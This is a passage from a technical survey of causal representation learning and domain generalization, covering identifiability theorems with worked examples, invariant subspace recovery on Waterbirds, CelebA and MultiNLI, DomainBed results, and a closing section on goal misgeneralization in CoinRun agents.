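Squires and colleagues assume that each latent is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the mixing map is also linear. They prove that a baseline environment plus one perfect intervention on each of the d latents determines the latents and the graph, up to the order and scale of the latents. In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. This makes d + 1 environments in total, where d counts both invariant and spurious latents.

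The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. The inverse covariance of the latents contains the coefficients of the sum

Σ_i (z_i − weighted sum of its direct causes)² / (noise variance of z_i).

Each mechanism contributes one term to the quadratic form of the inverse covariance. A single-node intervention replaces only the target's term, so subtracting the baseline's inverse covariance leaves the difference between the target's new and old terms. This difference has rank one if the target has no causes, because both terms are then multiples of z_i², and rank two if the target has causes and the intervention is perfect. A linear mixing map changes the coordinates to those of x but does not change the ranks.

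The learner can therefore start with the environments whose differences have rank one, which reveal the latents that have no causes. It then projects these latents out and looks for the next rank-one difference, continuing down the graph. When the mixing adds no noise, the user does not have to supply d, because it equals the rank of the observed covariance matrix.

### A worked example with two variables

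Let z₁ be a cause of z₂, with independent standard normal noise ε₁ and ε₂:

z₁ = ε₁,

z₂ = z₁ + ε₂.

The learner observes x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. In environment 1, a perfect intervention lowers the variance of z₁ to 1/4. In environment 2, a perfect intervention makes z₂ independent of z₁ and gives z₂ variance 1/4. The sums and inverse covariances follow, with semicolons separating rows.

| Environment | Sum over mechanisms | Inverse covariance of x | Difference from baseline |
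|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)² | [2 −3; −3 5] | – |
| 1 | 4z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)² | [5 −6; −6 8] | [3 −3; −3 3] |
| 2 | z₁² + 4z₂² | [1 −1; −1 5] | [−1 2; 2 0] |

The learner is given only the matrices. The first difference has rank one and equals 3(x₁ − x₂)², so the target in environment 1 has no causes and is proportional to x₁ − x₂, which is z₁. The second difference has rank two, so the target in environment 2 has a cause, which can only be z₁. Since the intervention was perfect, this target must be uncorrelated with z₁ in environment 2. Up to scale, the only combination of x₁ and x₂ that meets this condition is x₂, which is z₂.

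Ordinary covariances would not identify the intervention's target. When the variance of z₁ falls by 3/4, the variance of z₂ and the covariance between the two also fall by 3/4, because the change passes along the arrow from z₁ to z₂. The covariance matrix therefore changes in the same way for both variables, although only the mechanism of z₁ has changed.

Without environment 2, the learner could not determine the graph. Two independent latents, z₁ and z₂ − z₁, would fit the baseline and environment 1 as well as z₁ and z₂ with an arrow between them. Squires and colleagues extend this construction to any number of latents to prove their lower bound, which is for the worst choice of intervention targets. If the only intervention were on z₂, the learner could identify both the arrow and the target from the rank-two difference, but their preliminary computations suggest that the rest of the model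 would remain undetermined.

A soft intervention can also mislead the learner. Suppose environment 2 had only lowered the variance of ε₂ to 1/4, without changing how z₂ depends on z₁. The difference would then be 3(z₂ − z₁)², which has rank one, and the data would again fit two independent latents. Squires and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a soft intervention on a variable with causes changes more than its noise variance. Even then, soft interventions reveal only which latents cause which others, directly or indirectly, and do not uniquely determine the latents themselves.

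Linear causal disentanglement is also possible with more latents than observed variables, but covariances alone are then not enough. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that one perfect intervention per latent is still enough in this case if the noise is non-Gaussian and the learner also uses higher-order statistics.

### Nonlinear mixing

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the count of d + 1 environments for almost any smooth, invertible mixing map, provided that the latents are still linear and Gaussian. They replace inverse covariances of x, which a nonlinear map would scramble, with ratios of densities. As in the exponential-family proof, the effect of the mixing map on the density cancels in the ratio. In the example, the ratio for environment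 1 gives

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = log 2 − (3/2) z₁²,

whatever the mixing map. The learner can therefore compute z₁² for every input. In general, each intervention reveals a quadratic function of the latents, and Buchholz and colleagues prove that d of these functions determine the latents up to a linear map. Squires and colleagues' result then separates them.

For ten correlated normal latents, the exponential-family theorem's variability condition requires 66 combinations of label and environment, and the theorem still leaves the latents linearly mixed. With single-node perfect interventions, 11 environments separate them completely. Fewer environments are enough because we know that only one mechanism changed each time.

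The assumptions cannot be relaxed much. Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample with d − 2 interventions in which the latents are not identifiable even up to a linear map, though they leave open whether d − 1 interventions would be enough for identifiability up to a linear map. They also show that the theorem does not extend to arbitrary noise distributions, and that do-interventions cannot replace perfect ones.

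Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the linear Gaussian assumption and allow any causal mechanisms with smooth densities that are positive everywhere. They require two different perfect interventions on each latent, or 2d environments for d latents, but no baseline. The learner has to know which two environments share a target, though not what the target is. It could know this if an experimenter runs the same apparatus at two settings.

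A pair of this kind isolates its target directly. Both environments use the same mechanisms for every variable except z_i, so everything else cancels from the ratio of their densities, leaving

p(x | first environment) / p(x | second environment) = p̃_i(z_i) / p̃′_i(z_i),

where p̃_i and p̃′_i are the two distributions of z_i. If this ratio always rises or always falls with z_i, it determines z_i for every input, up to a one-to-one rescaling. A shift in the mean of a normal distribution satisfies the condition. A change in variance alone does not, because the ratio then takes the same value on both sides of the mean.

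With only two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues need just a baseline environment and one perfect intervention on each latent. The learner does not know which latent each intervention targets, so it might fit a model with the targets swapped. The theorem excludes this with a genericity condition, which requires that the original and intervened mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. The condition plays a similar role to general position in the linear methods, and should hold if the experimenter chooses the intervened mechanisms separately from the original ones.

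### General environments without single-node interventions

Jin and Syrgkanis allow each environment to change the weights and noise levels of all the latents at once. They require linear mechanisms, a linear mixing map, and independent noise terms that all have different distributions, at most one Gaussian. The weights of each latent on its direct causes must also be in general position across environments. Under these conditions, d environments determine the causal graph exactly but may leave some latents mixed with their causes.

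The two-variable graph shows why. Suppose that z₂ = w_e z₁ + noise, where the weight w_e depends on the environment, and define v = z₂ + 5z₁. Then

v = (w_e + 5) z₁ + noise,

which has the same form as the original equation. No environment of this type can show that z₂ is the real variable and v is not. A perfect intervention could, because it would make z₂ independent of z₁ but leave v dependent on it.

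In general, this ambiguity mixes a latent with one of its direct causes whenever that cause also directly affects everything the latent affects. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that it is unavoidable in their setting. It also remains in nonlinear models if the learner has only soft interventions, even when each targets a single latent.

The result also shows that changing many mechanisms at once can be an advantage. With d latent variables, some graphs need on the order of d² single-node soft interventions to reach the same guarantee, whereas d general environments are always enough if their weights are in general position.

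The table shows how many environments each theorem requires for the earlier example of five invariant and 100 spurious dimensions, so d = 105.

| Theorem | Latents | Mixing | Environments | For d = 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Baseline and one perfect intervention per latent | 106 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Nonlinear | Baseline and one perfect intervention per latent | 106 |
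| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | Nonlinear | Two perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs | 210 |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear, non-Gaussian | Linear | d general environments | 105 |

### Is full identification necessary?

ISR-Cov, Wang and colleagues' covariance method, needs only two environments for a problem of this size under its own assumptions. It needs fewer partly because it solves an easier problem, in which it doesn't have to recover the causal graph or the individual invariant features.

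The two goals also favour different environments. In the linear case, let S₀ and S₁ be the covariances of the latents before and after an intervention. Since

S₁ − S₀ = S₁(S₀⁻¹ − S₁⁻¹)S₀,

the difference between the covariances has the same rank as the difference between their inverses, which is one or two for a single-node intervention. Each such environment therefore reveals at most two spurious directions to ISR-Cov. With 100 spurious dimensions, the learner would need at least 50 interventions to see them all. A single environment that changes all 100 variances would reveal them at once, provided that the spurious latents do not influence the invariant ones. For identifying latents by Squires and colleagues' method, however, that environment would be useless, because it changes too many mechanisms.

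Full identification also requires interventions on the features that a classifier should keep. In the hospital example, a perfect intervention on lesion size would make it independent of the disease. Lesion size would then predict nothing in that environment, so it would not be an invariant feature across the whole training set. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem has a similar drawback if the label is one of the variables in the graph, because a feature that depends on the label through a fixed weight violates their condition. After identifying the latents, the user still has to decide which of the changes seen in training could occur in deployment.

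Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that invariance across data sets, rather than intervention, identifies latent variables. The learner needs groups of data sets in which some block of latents is invariant in a known way. The block may have the same values in paired observations, the same distribution in different environments, or the same optimal prediction weights, as in IRM. They show that 30 existing identifiability results follow from this framework. Recovering the variables may not require causal assumptions such as interventions, although recovering the causal graph still does.

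Their framework leads to a weaker goal called block-identifiability, which means recovering a group of latents up to an invertible mixing within the group. This is enough to drop spurious features, because a flexible classifier can undo any such mixing within the invariant block. Buchholz and colleagues' counterexample with d − 2 interventions mixes two latents that no intervention targets. If both are invariant, the mixing is harmless for the same reason.

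Block-identifiability still depends on how the spurious features shift. Yao and colleagues require any function of the latents that depends on something outside the block to break the invariance. This requirement excludes both the low-rank counterexample and the rotated pair of standard normal features from the previous section. The learner must also be given the size of the block, just as ISR-Mean must be given d_c.

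Yao and colleagues support their argument with a synthetic experiment in which methods designed for interventional data needed only a distributional invariance, even when the changes were not valid interventions. They also report better estimates of treatment effects on a real ecological data set that did not fit the assumptions of earlier multiview and interventional methods. These results weaken the case for requiring single-node interventions.

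### Finite samples

The linear method depends on deciding whether a matrix has rank one or two, but sampling noise in finite data gives every matrix full rank. Squires and colleagues therefore treat a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for more than 99% of the total.

A rule like this can miss weak causes. Suppose that z₂ = 0.1z₁ + ε₂ in the baseline, that the learner observes z₁ and z₂ directly, and that a perfect intervention on z₂ lowers its variance to 1/4. The difference between the inverse covariances is

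[−0.01 0.1; 0.1 3],

with singular values of about 3.003 and 0.013. The larger one accounts for 99.6% of their sum, so the method would conclude that z₂ has no causes, even with unlimited data. Raising the threshold would fix this case but make the method more sensitive to noise.

Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 random models with five latents and ten observed variables, using 2,500 to 250,000 samples. The errors fell as the sample size grew. They then built a more realistic simulation from gene-expression measurements of lung cancer cells. Its causal effects were weaker, so they used one million to 100 million samples, and they recovered the model. The real data set contains only 90,000 cells and 83 mutations, or about 1,100 cells per mutation. They also ran the method on this data set and describe the output as exploratory.

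Jin and Syrgkanis tested their algorithm on random linear models with five, eight or ten latents. It recovered about 80% of the models at each size. The estimated latents had a median error below 1%, up to the ambiguity in their theorem, but estimates of the latents subject to that ambiguity were much further from the true variables.

For nonlinear mixing, Buchholz and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish baseline samples from samples under each intervention. Its last layer has the quadratic form that the theory predicts for the density ratio. On synthetic data with five latents, 100 observed variables and 10,000 samples per environment, the average correlation between the true and estimated latents was 0.99. On simple rendered images of moving balls, whose coordinates were the latents, the average correlation was 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten.

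These experiments used interventions that shifted the target's mean. When the interventions changed only variances and the mixing was linear, the same nonlinear network reached a correlation of 0.05, while a version restricted to linear functions reached 0.90. The theorem covers both kinds of intervention. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization, explaining that training without mean shifts often stops at a poor solution.

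### A test with real light

Most evaluations in this field use synthetic data generated to match the method's assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical system whose true latent variables are known. The system is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarizers in the middle and a camera at the other end, along with several light sensors. The latents are the system's five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The observations are the images and sensor readings.

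The mixing map is simple by the standards of this field. Pixel brightness is roughly linear in the light settings until the camera overexposes, and the two polarizers dim the light according to a known physical law. Reflections from the polarizers' frames show each polarizer's angle, so different inputs produce different images. An ordinary supervised model could recover all five inputs from held-out images, so the images contain the necessary information.

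Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. To test Buchholz and colleagues' method, they drew the inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model and shifted the mean of one input in each of five environments. With the baseline, this gave the six environments that the theorem requires, each with 10,000 images. They also used a deterministic simulator to produce a second set of images from the same inputs.

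| Images | Correlation with true latents | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

On the real images, five runs from different random starting points also produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process. The light source flickers, the camera introduces noise, and the polarizer angles affect the strength of both. Buchholz and colleagues' theory extends to additive noise in the observations, but the tunnel's noise is not additive.

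Noise is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The simulator that produced the artificial images is a small neural network, so its output may be easier for another network to invert. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would help separate the two explanations.

The second method used several views of the same event, such as an image and a set of sensor readings, and tried to recover the inputs that the views share. It failed to separate the two polarizer angles, even though one view included a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with one of them. The third method used time series with interventions. None of the three methods consistently recovered the inputs, and most failed even on the simulated data. Simple coding errors are an unlikely cause, because Gamella and colleagues first checked their code on synthetic data like that in the original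 papers, and the developers of the first two methods helped them run the software.

The test favoured the methods in one respect, because the experimenters chose the causal model and carried out the interventions themselves. For Buchholz and colleagues' method, this meant that each environment had a single target and every latent was a target once. The results show that the methods can fail even when these conditions hold, because of ordinary properties of a camera and a lamp. They do not show whether natural environments meet the conditions.

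## How the methods perform on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

A trained neural network can help when the mixing map is nonlinear. Its hidden layers turn pixels or words into features from which a linear last layer predicts the label, so a linear method may work on those features even if it would fail on the raw input. Wang and colleagues apply ISR to such features to correct an already trained network. The theorems do not cover this use, because nothing guarantees that the features follow the linear Gaussian model.

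### Subspace recovery on a trained network

Wang and colleagues run the training data through the network and record the inputs to its last layer (2,048 numbers per image for ResNet-50). They compress these features with PCA and use ISR-Mean or ISR-Cov to find the spurious directions. They then replace the last layer with a logistic regression on the corrected features.

In practice, they shrink the spurious directions instead of deleting them. This discourages logistic regression from relying on those directions because the software they use penalizes squared weights by default. If a feature is shrunk tenfold, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect, which makes the penalty on that weight 100 times larger. Without the penalty, shrinking would not change the classifier's predictions.

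The experiments tested the method on three data sets, each with a known spurious attribute. Waterbirds places photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,000 training images show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions.

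The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious attribute where the model does worst. Wang and colleagues started from networks trained with ERM, reweighting (which counts rare groups more heavily in the loss) or GroupDRO (which concentrates on the group with the highest loss).

| Data and training | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
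| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI, reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

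The gains after ERM are large. ISR-Cov also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 90.5%, but lowered it on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe average accuracy as staying around the same level.

Applying ISR after GroupDRO changed the Waterbirds result by less than half a point in either direction, which is within the variation between runs. GroupDRO had already used the background labels to make the network rely less on the background, so ISR had little left to correct. On all three data sets, GroupDRO alone did better than ERM followed by either version of ISR.

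ISR takes less computation because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It can also work with few environment labels. When Wang and colleagues kept only 10% of the background labels on Waterbirds, ISR-Mean still raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM-trained model to 73.4%. With half of the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%.

### What two environments can reveal

Each of these data sets has only two environments, defined by the spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, images with water backgrounds form one environment and images with land backgrounds form the other. The environment labels therefore already identify the spurious feature, whereas in the hospital example the learner knows which hospital each scan came from but has to discover which features are spurious.

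The data also depart from the linear Gaussian model, in which the spurious feature predicts the label within each environment and the share of each label is the same in every environment. In Waterbirds, every image in an environment has the same type of background, so the background type cannot distinguish the birds within an environment. It predicts the label only in the pooled data, because waterbirds make up a much larger share of one environment than of the other.

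*Spawrious* (2023) points out that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen test domains. The Waterbirds test images show the same two types of background in different proportions, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on a new background, such as a car park.

With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction for each class it uses, from a feature space with up to 2,048 dimensions. One direction can still be enough if the background changes the features in a simple way. Suppose that the features of an image are

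a(bird) + b + noise.

The difference between the average waterbird over water and the average waterbird on land is then b(water) − b(land), the direction in which the background moves the features. The gains therefore suggest that a trained network represents much of the background along one direction. They do not test whether d_s + 1 environments are enough to find d_s unknown spurious directions.

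The ISR-Cov theorem requires only two environments, which the data provides, but Wang and colleagues have to tune the number of spurious directions as a hyperparameter. The small amount of data is also a problem. A covariance matrix estimated from the 56 waterbirds on land has rank at most 55, so it contains no information about most of the 2,048 feature directions. Compressing the features first reduces this problem.

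An experiment with CLIP helps to separate the possible causes of the gains. Wang and colleagues kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a last layer on Waterbirds, with and without ISR. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Features | ERM last layer | Reweighted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| After ISR-Mean | 71.8% | 85.1% |
| After ISR-Cov | 55.8% | 83.3% |

The improvement from 53.0% to 71.8% must come from shrinking the direction that ISR-Mean found, because both figures come from newly fitted last layers. But reweighting the examples, with no search for spurious directions, improved accuracy by almost 30 points, and ISR-Mean then added less than three.

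ISR-Cov beat ISR-Mean by about six points on the ResNet features but trailed it by 16 on CLIP's. Perhaps a change of background shifts CLIP's features without much affecting their spread, which would leave ISR-Cov little to detect, but the experiment does not test this. The results do show that ISR-Cov, which needs fewer environments in theory, is not always the better choice when there are only two.

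### Balanced data and domain-adjusted regression

Reweighting works on fixed features because it stops the background from predicting the label. When each type of bird appears equally often on each background, a classifier gains little by relying on the background. The features only have to contain enough information about the bird itself, and neither general position nor a change of covariance is necessary.

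According to Wang and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that ERM learns both core and spurious features, and that retraining the last layer on balanced data matches or outperforms GroupDRO. Wang and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues, who claim that tuning only the last layer is better than tuning the whole network when the problem is a spurious correlation. If ERM's features are already good enough, the remaining task is to choose a robust linear classifier, which is the task ISR addresses.

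Last-layer retraining needs examples of every combination of label and spurious attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines what happens when some combinations are extremely rare, with only two samples per minority group in all but one of its data sets. Both last-layer retraining and GroupDRO struggled, and validation accuracy greatly overestimated test accuracy for the corrected models. According to the study, a long search over settings can select a model that classifies both samples correctly by chance. A model that guesses between two classes gets both right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 models guessing independently would almost certainly do so.

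ISR-Mean may have an advantage here because it can estimate the background direction from one class. If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, balancing the groups is impossible. Landbirds still appear on both backgrounds, however, and the difference between their average features on the two backgrounds gives the direction. This works only if the background affects the features of both kinds of bird in the same way.

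Domain-adjusted regression, which Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2022, also assumes that ERM has learned useful features. It transforms each domain's features so that the domains share similar optimal predictors, rather than discarding the features that change. For example, if one hospital's scanner adds 10 units to every brightness reading, subtracting each hospital's average brightness lets one rule work for all the hospitals, provided they have a similar mix of patients, whereas ISR-Mean would remove brightness.

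A new hospital needs its own adjustment, which the learner has to guess from the training hospitals if it has no data from the new one. The method also can't repair a feature whose relation to the label reverses, since subtracting an average does not change the sign of a correlation.

### DomainBed and the strength of ERM

Neither ISR paper tests on the standard image benchmarks with several domains, such as PACS, VLCS and DomainNet. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, which compares fourteen algorithms on seven benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ERM carefully and tuned every method under the same conditions, ERM performed as well as the best specialized methods.

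*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, also argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed offers three such rules: validate on held-out data from the training domains, validate on a training domain left out of training, or validate on the test domain. The last rule uses information that a real learner does not have. ISR and IFM need such a rule because they take d_c as an input, and the first rule is a poor guide to its value.

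*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* found a similar pattern in medical data. The 2021 study added artificial spurious correlations of different strengths and reversed them at test time. Domain generalization methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they performed well below an ideal ERM model that ignored the spurious feature.

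*Understanding Domain Generalization* still reports no clear evidence that specialized methods outperform ERM across the standard benchmarks. It does find that they help in synthetic experiments with mislabelled examples. With limited data, ERM can use spurious features to fit the wrong labels, and the specialized methods are less prone to this.

### Too few training domains?

One explanation is that the benchmarks contain too few domains. DomainBed's data sets have between three and six, including the one held out for testing. PACS, for example, has seven classes and leaves three domains for training. Even if every class mean shifted in its own directions, ISR-Multiclass could find at most 7 × 2 = 14 spurious directions.

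Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, support this explanation with a lower bound. They draw E training domains at random and give the learner unlimited data from each. They then measure the excess error, which is how much higher the learner's average error is than that of the best single classifier for the mixture of all domains. For some distribution of domains, the excess error of any learner is at least

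c · min{(m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E)}.

The constant c is unspecified, m is the number of distinct inputs, and h measures how consistently the domains agree on the labels. The bound requires that the classifier class have VC dimension at least m, and that there be at least as many domains as that VC dimension. Ignoring c, the bound gives about 2,000 domains when h = 1 and 40,000 when h is close to zero, for m = 101 and an excess error of 5%.

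In the proof's hard case, the label of each input varies randomly between domains. Suppose a symptom indicates disease in 52% of hospitals and no disease in the other 48%. Knowing everything about one hospital gives the learner only one random outcome. Even with 625 hospitals, the standard error of the estimated share is two percentage points, as large as the margin over 50% that the learner has to detect.

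This case contains no invariant features, so the theorem does not contradict the guarantees that need only a few environments, and it cannot show that PACS has too few domains for a method that uses invariant features. Wang, Wu and Zhang also write that the theorem predicts that future algorithms will fail on data sets such as Colored MNIST, which has two training domains. But a worst-case bound cannot predict failure on a particular data set, and Eastwood and colleagues' quantile method had already done well on Colored MNIST.

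Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained nine algorithms on 2 to 192 domains of Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose digits are turned by different angles. They chose these data sets because changing one number creates a new domain, which is not possible with PACS or VLCS. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST for three of the algorithms.

| Training domains | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 65.9% |
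| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.3% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the labels are random errors. With 192 domains, ERM and CORAL come within one percentage point of this limit.

ERM improves largely because of how Wang, Wu and Zhang created the domains. For each domain, they drew the strength of the link between colour and label uniformly from 0 to 1, so red indicated one label in some domains and the other label in the rest. As the number of domains grows, these links cancel in the pooled data. The standard deviation of the average link is 0.14 with four domains and 0.02 with 192. ERM then gains almost nothing by using colour. Adding domains would not cancel a correlation that runs the same way in nearly all of them, such as cows standing on grass in nearly every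 country.

The number of images is another possible cause. Most of ERM's improvement occurred between four and ten domains, and because each domain contained 7,000 images, models trained on ten domains also had more training data. The IRM results are further evidence that the number of domains is not the only limit. In theory, IRM needs two environments for a single binary feature such as colour, yet it was worse than ERM at every number of domains in the table. However, Wang, Wu and Zhang used default settings throughout, and they note that IRM is sensitive to its settings.

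### Pretraining changes what counts as unseen

Models now often start from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how much of the progress on DomainBed comes from this pretraining. They used a version of CLIP, which learns to place an image close to its caption in a shared feature space. Before any training on the benchmark, they measured how close the model placed each test image to its correct class name. This alignment score strongly predicted whether a model would classify the image correctly after training.

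They first removed images with very low alignment scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. They then split the remaining images in five DomainBed data sets into high and low alignment. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | All images | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
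| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, the practical method closest to IFM, was slightly worse than ERM in every column. CLIP outperformed both without any training on the benchmark's training domains. CLIPood, which fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to its pretrained state, did much better than ERM or CORAL. For these models, preserving what the network learned in pretraining helped more than matching features across three to five domains.

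Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalize. The low-alignment images are also harder to classify, often because the object is small, and even the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. CLIPood lost almost 28, so difficulty explains only part of its drop. The gap between the two models was largest on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs, where CLIPood classified 20% of the low-alignment images correctly and the model trained on the test domain classified 83%.

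Pretraining makes it hard to compare these results with the number of environments the theory requires. A learner may train on three domains of PACS and test on sketches, but its pretraining data probably included many sketches. The effective number of training environments is then unknown and much larger than three. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains, to measure generalization more accurately.

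### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

ERM may also do well because using spurious features does not reduce accuracy on many benchmarks. In the linear example from the first section, the classifier that used the spurious block was more accurate than the invariant predictor (99% against 84%) until the spurious mean reversed. If the test environment instead keeps the direction of the spurious mean but halves its length, that classifier is still 91% accurate. With the direction unchanged, it beats the invariant predictor whenever the spurious mean retains more than (√5 − 1)/4, or about 31%, of its length. On a benchmark with such a shift, a method that removed the spurious features would be less accurate than ERM.

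Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this flaw. Their evidence is accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate in the new environment. If spurious features were harmful in the new environment, models that gained accuracy from them in training should lose accuracy at test time, and the strong positive correlation should disappear. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and find that most leading data sets still show the correlation.

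Earlier work had pointed to the same problem. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which new environments contain new kinds of features, from correlation shift, in which the link between a feature and the label changes. A benchmark of photographs and sketches mainly has diversity shift. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in benchmarks such as VLCS, domain-specific features do not correlate with the classes. If dogs and horses both appear as sketches, the sketch style does not help tell them apart. Colored MNIST is the exception in DomainBed, because its test domain reverses the link between colour and label.

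Other studies dispute how common the positive pattern is. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compares models trained with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. It finds that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data for Camelyon17 (tumour scans from five hospitals) and for four of five other data sets. Choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data can therefore mean choosing one that does worse on new data.

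The correlation depends on training conditions as well as on the benchmark. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that adding enough wrong labels to the training data can turn the correlation negative on Colored MNIST and on a modified set of satellite images. In the satellite experiment, stopping training before the model fitted the wrong labels kept the correlation positive.

Averages can also hide failures within a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for groups of test images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will probably find some groups by chance, but the groups' size and the similarity of their images make chance a less likely explanation. Accuracy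 on a whole benchmark can therefore rise with ordinary accuracy even if spurious features harm accuracy on many of its images.

For future benchmarks, the 2026 version of the misspecification paper suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change the link between a feature and the label. Testing the environment counts would also require enough natural environments to vary E. WILDS would allow such a test, since its wildlife photographs come from 323 camera locations and its satellite images from 80 domains. So far, Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have varied the number of environments only on synthetic data.

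## Whether designed variation in agent training meets the assumptions

Programmers build the environments in which they train agents, so they can choose what varies, whereas nobody chose how hospitals or camera sites differ. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a game, a simulator or a piece of software and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, to earn more reward. Designers often vary the training on purpose to make agents more robust. Whether this variation meets the assumptions under which a few environments provably suffice depends on what varies and how the learner uses it.

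Papers on reinforcement learning often use "environment" for a whole game. To apply the theory, we have to use the word for one type of level or one simulator setting, which can produce any number of episodes. The invariant feature is whatever the reward depends on, and a spurious feature is a proxy that coincides with it in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the proxy.

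### CoinRun in the linear model

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A program generates the levels. In each one, a character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

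A small version of the linear model shows why more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose we want to predict whether reaching a given position in a level brings the reward, using two features, each with noise of variance 1. The first, z₁, measures whether the coin is there, and the second, z₂, measures whether the right-hand end is there. In ordinary levels, the class mean of the rewarded positions is (1, 1). New layouts, colours and obstacles don't change this mean, so ISR-Mean keeps both features, however many such level types we add. "Go right" is therefore a false invariant of the kind that the low-rank counterexample produces.

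If training adds a second level type in which the coin is never at the right-hand end, the rewarded positions in that type have mean (1, −1). The rewarded-class means of the two level types then differ only along z₂, so ISR-Mean removes z₂ and keeps the coin feature. There is one spurious dimension, so the theorem requires d_s + 1 = 2 environments, and the two level types meet that requirement.

Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. With just 2% of such levels, the agents missed the coin far less often at test time, and larger shares reduced misses further. They used ordinary training on the pooled levels, with no method for removing spurious features.

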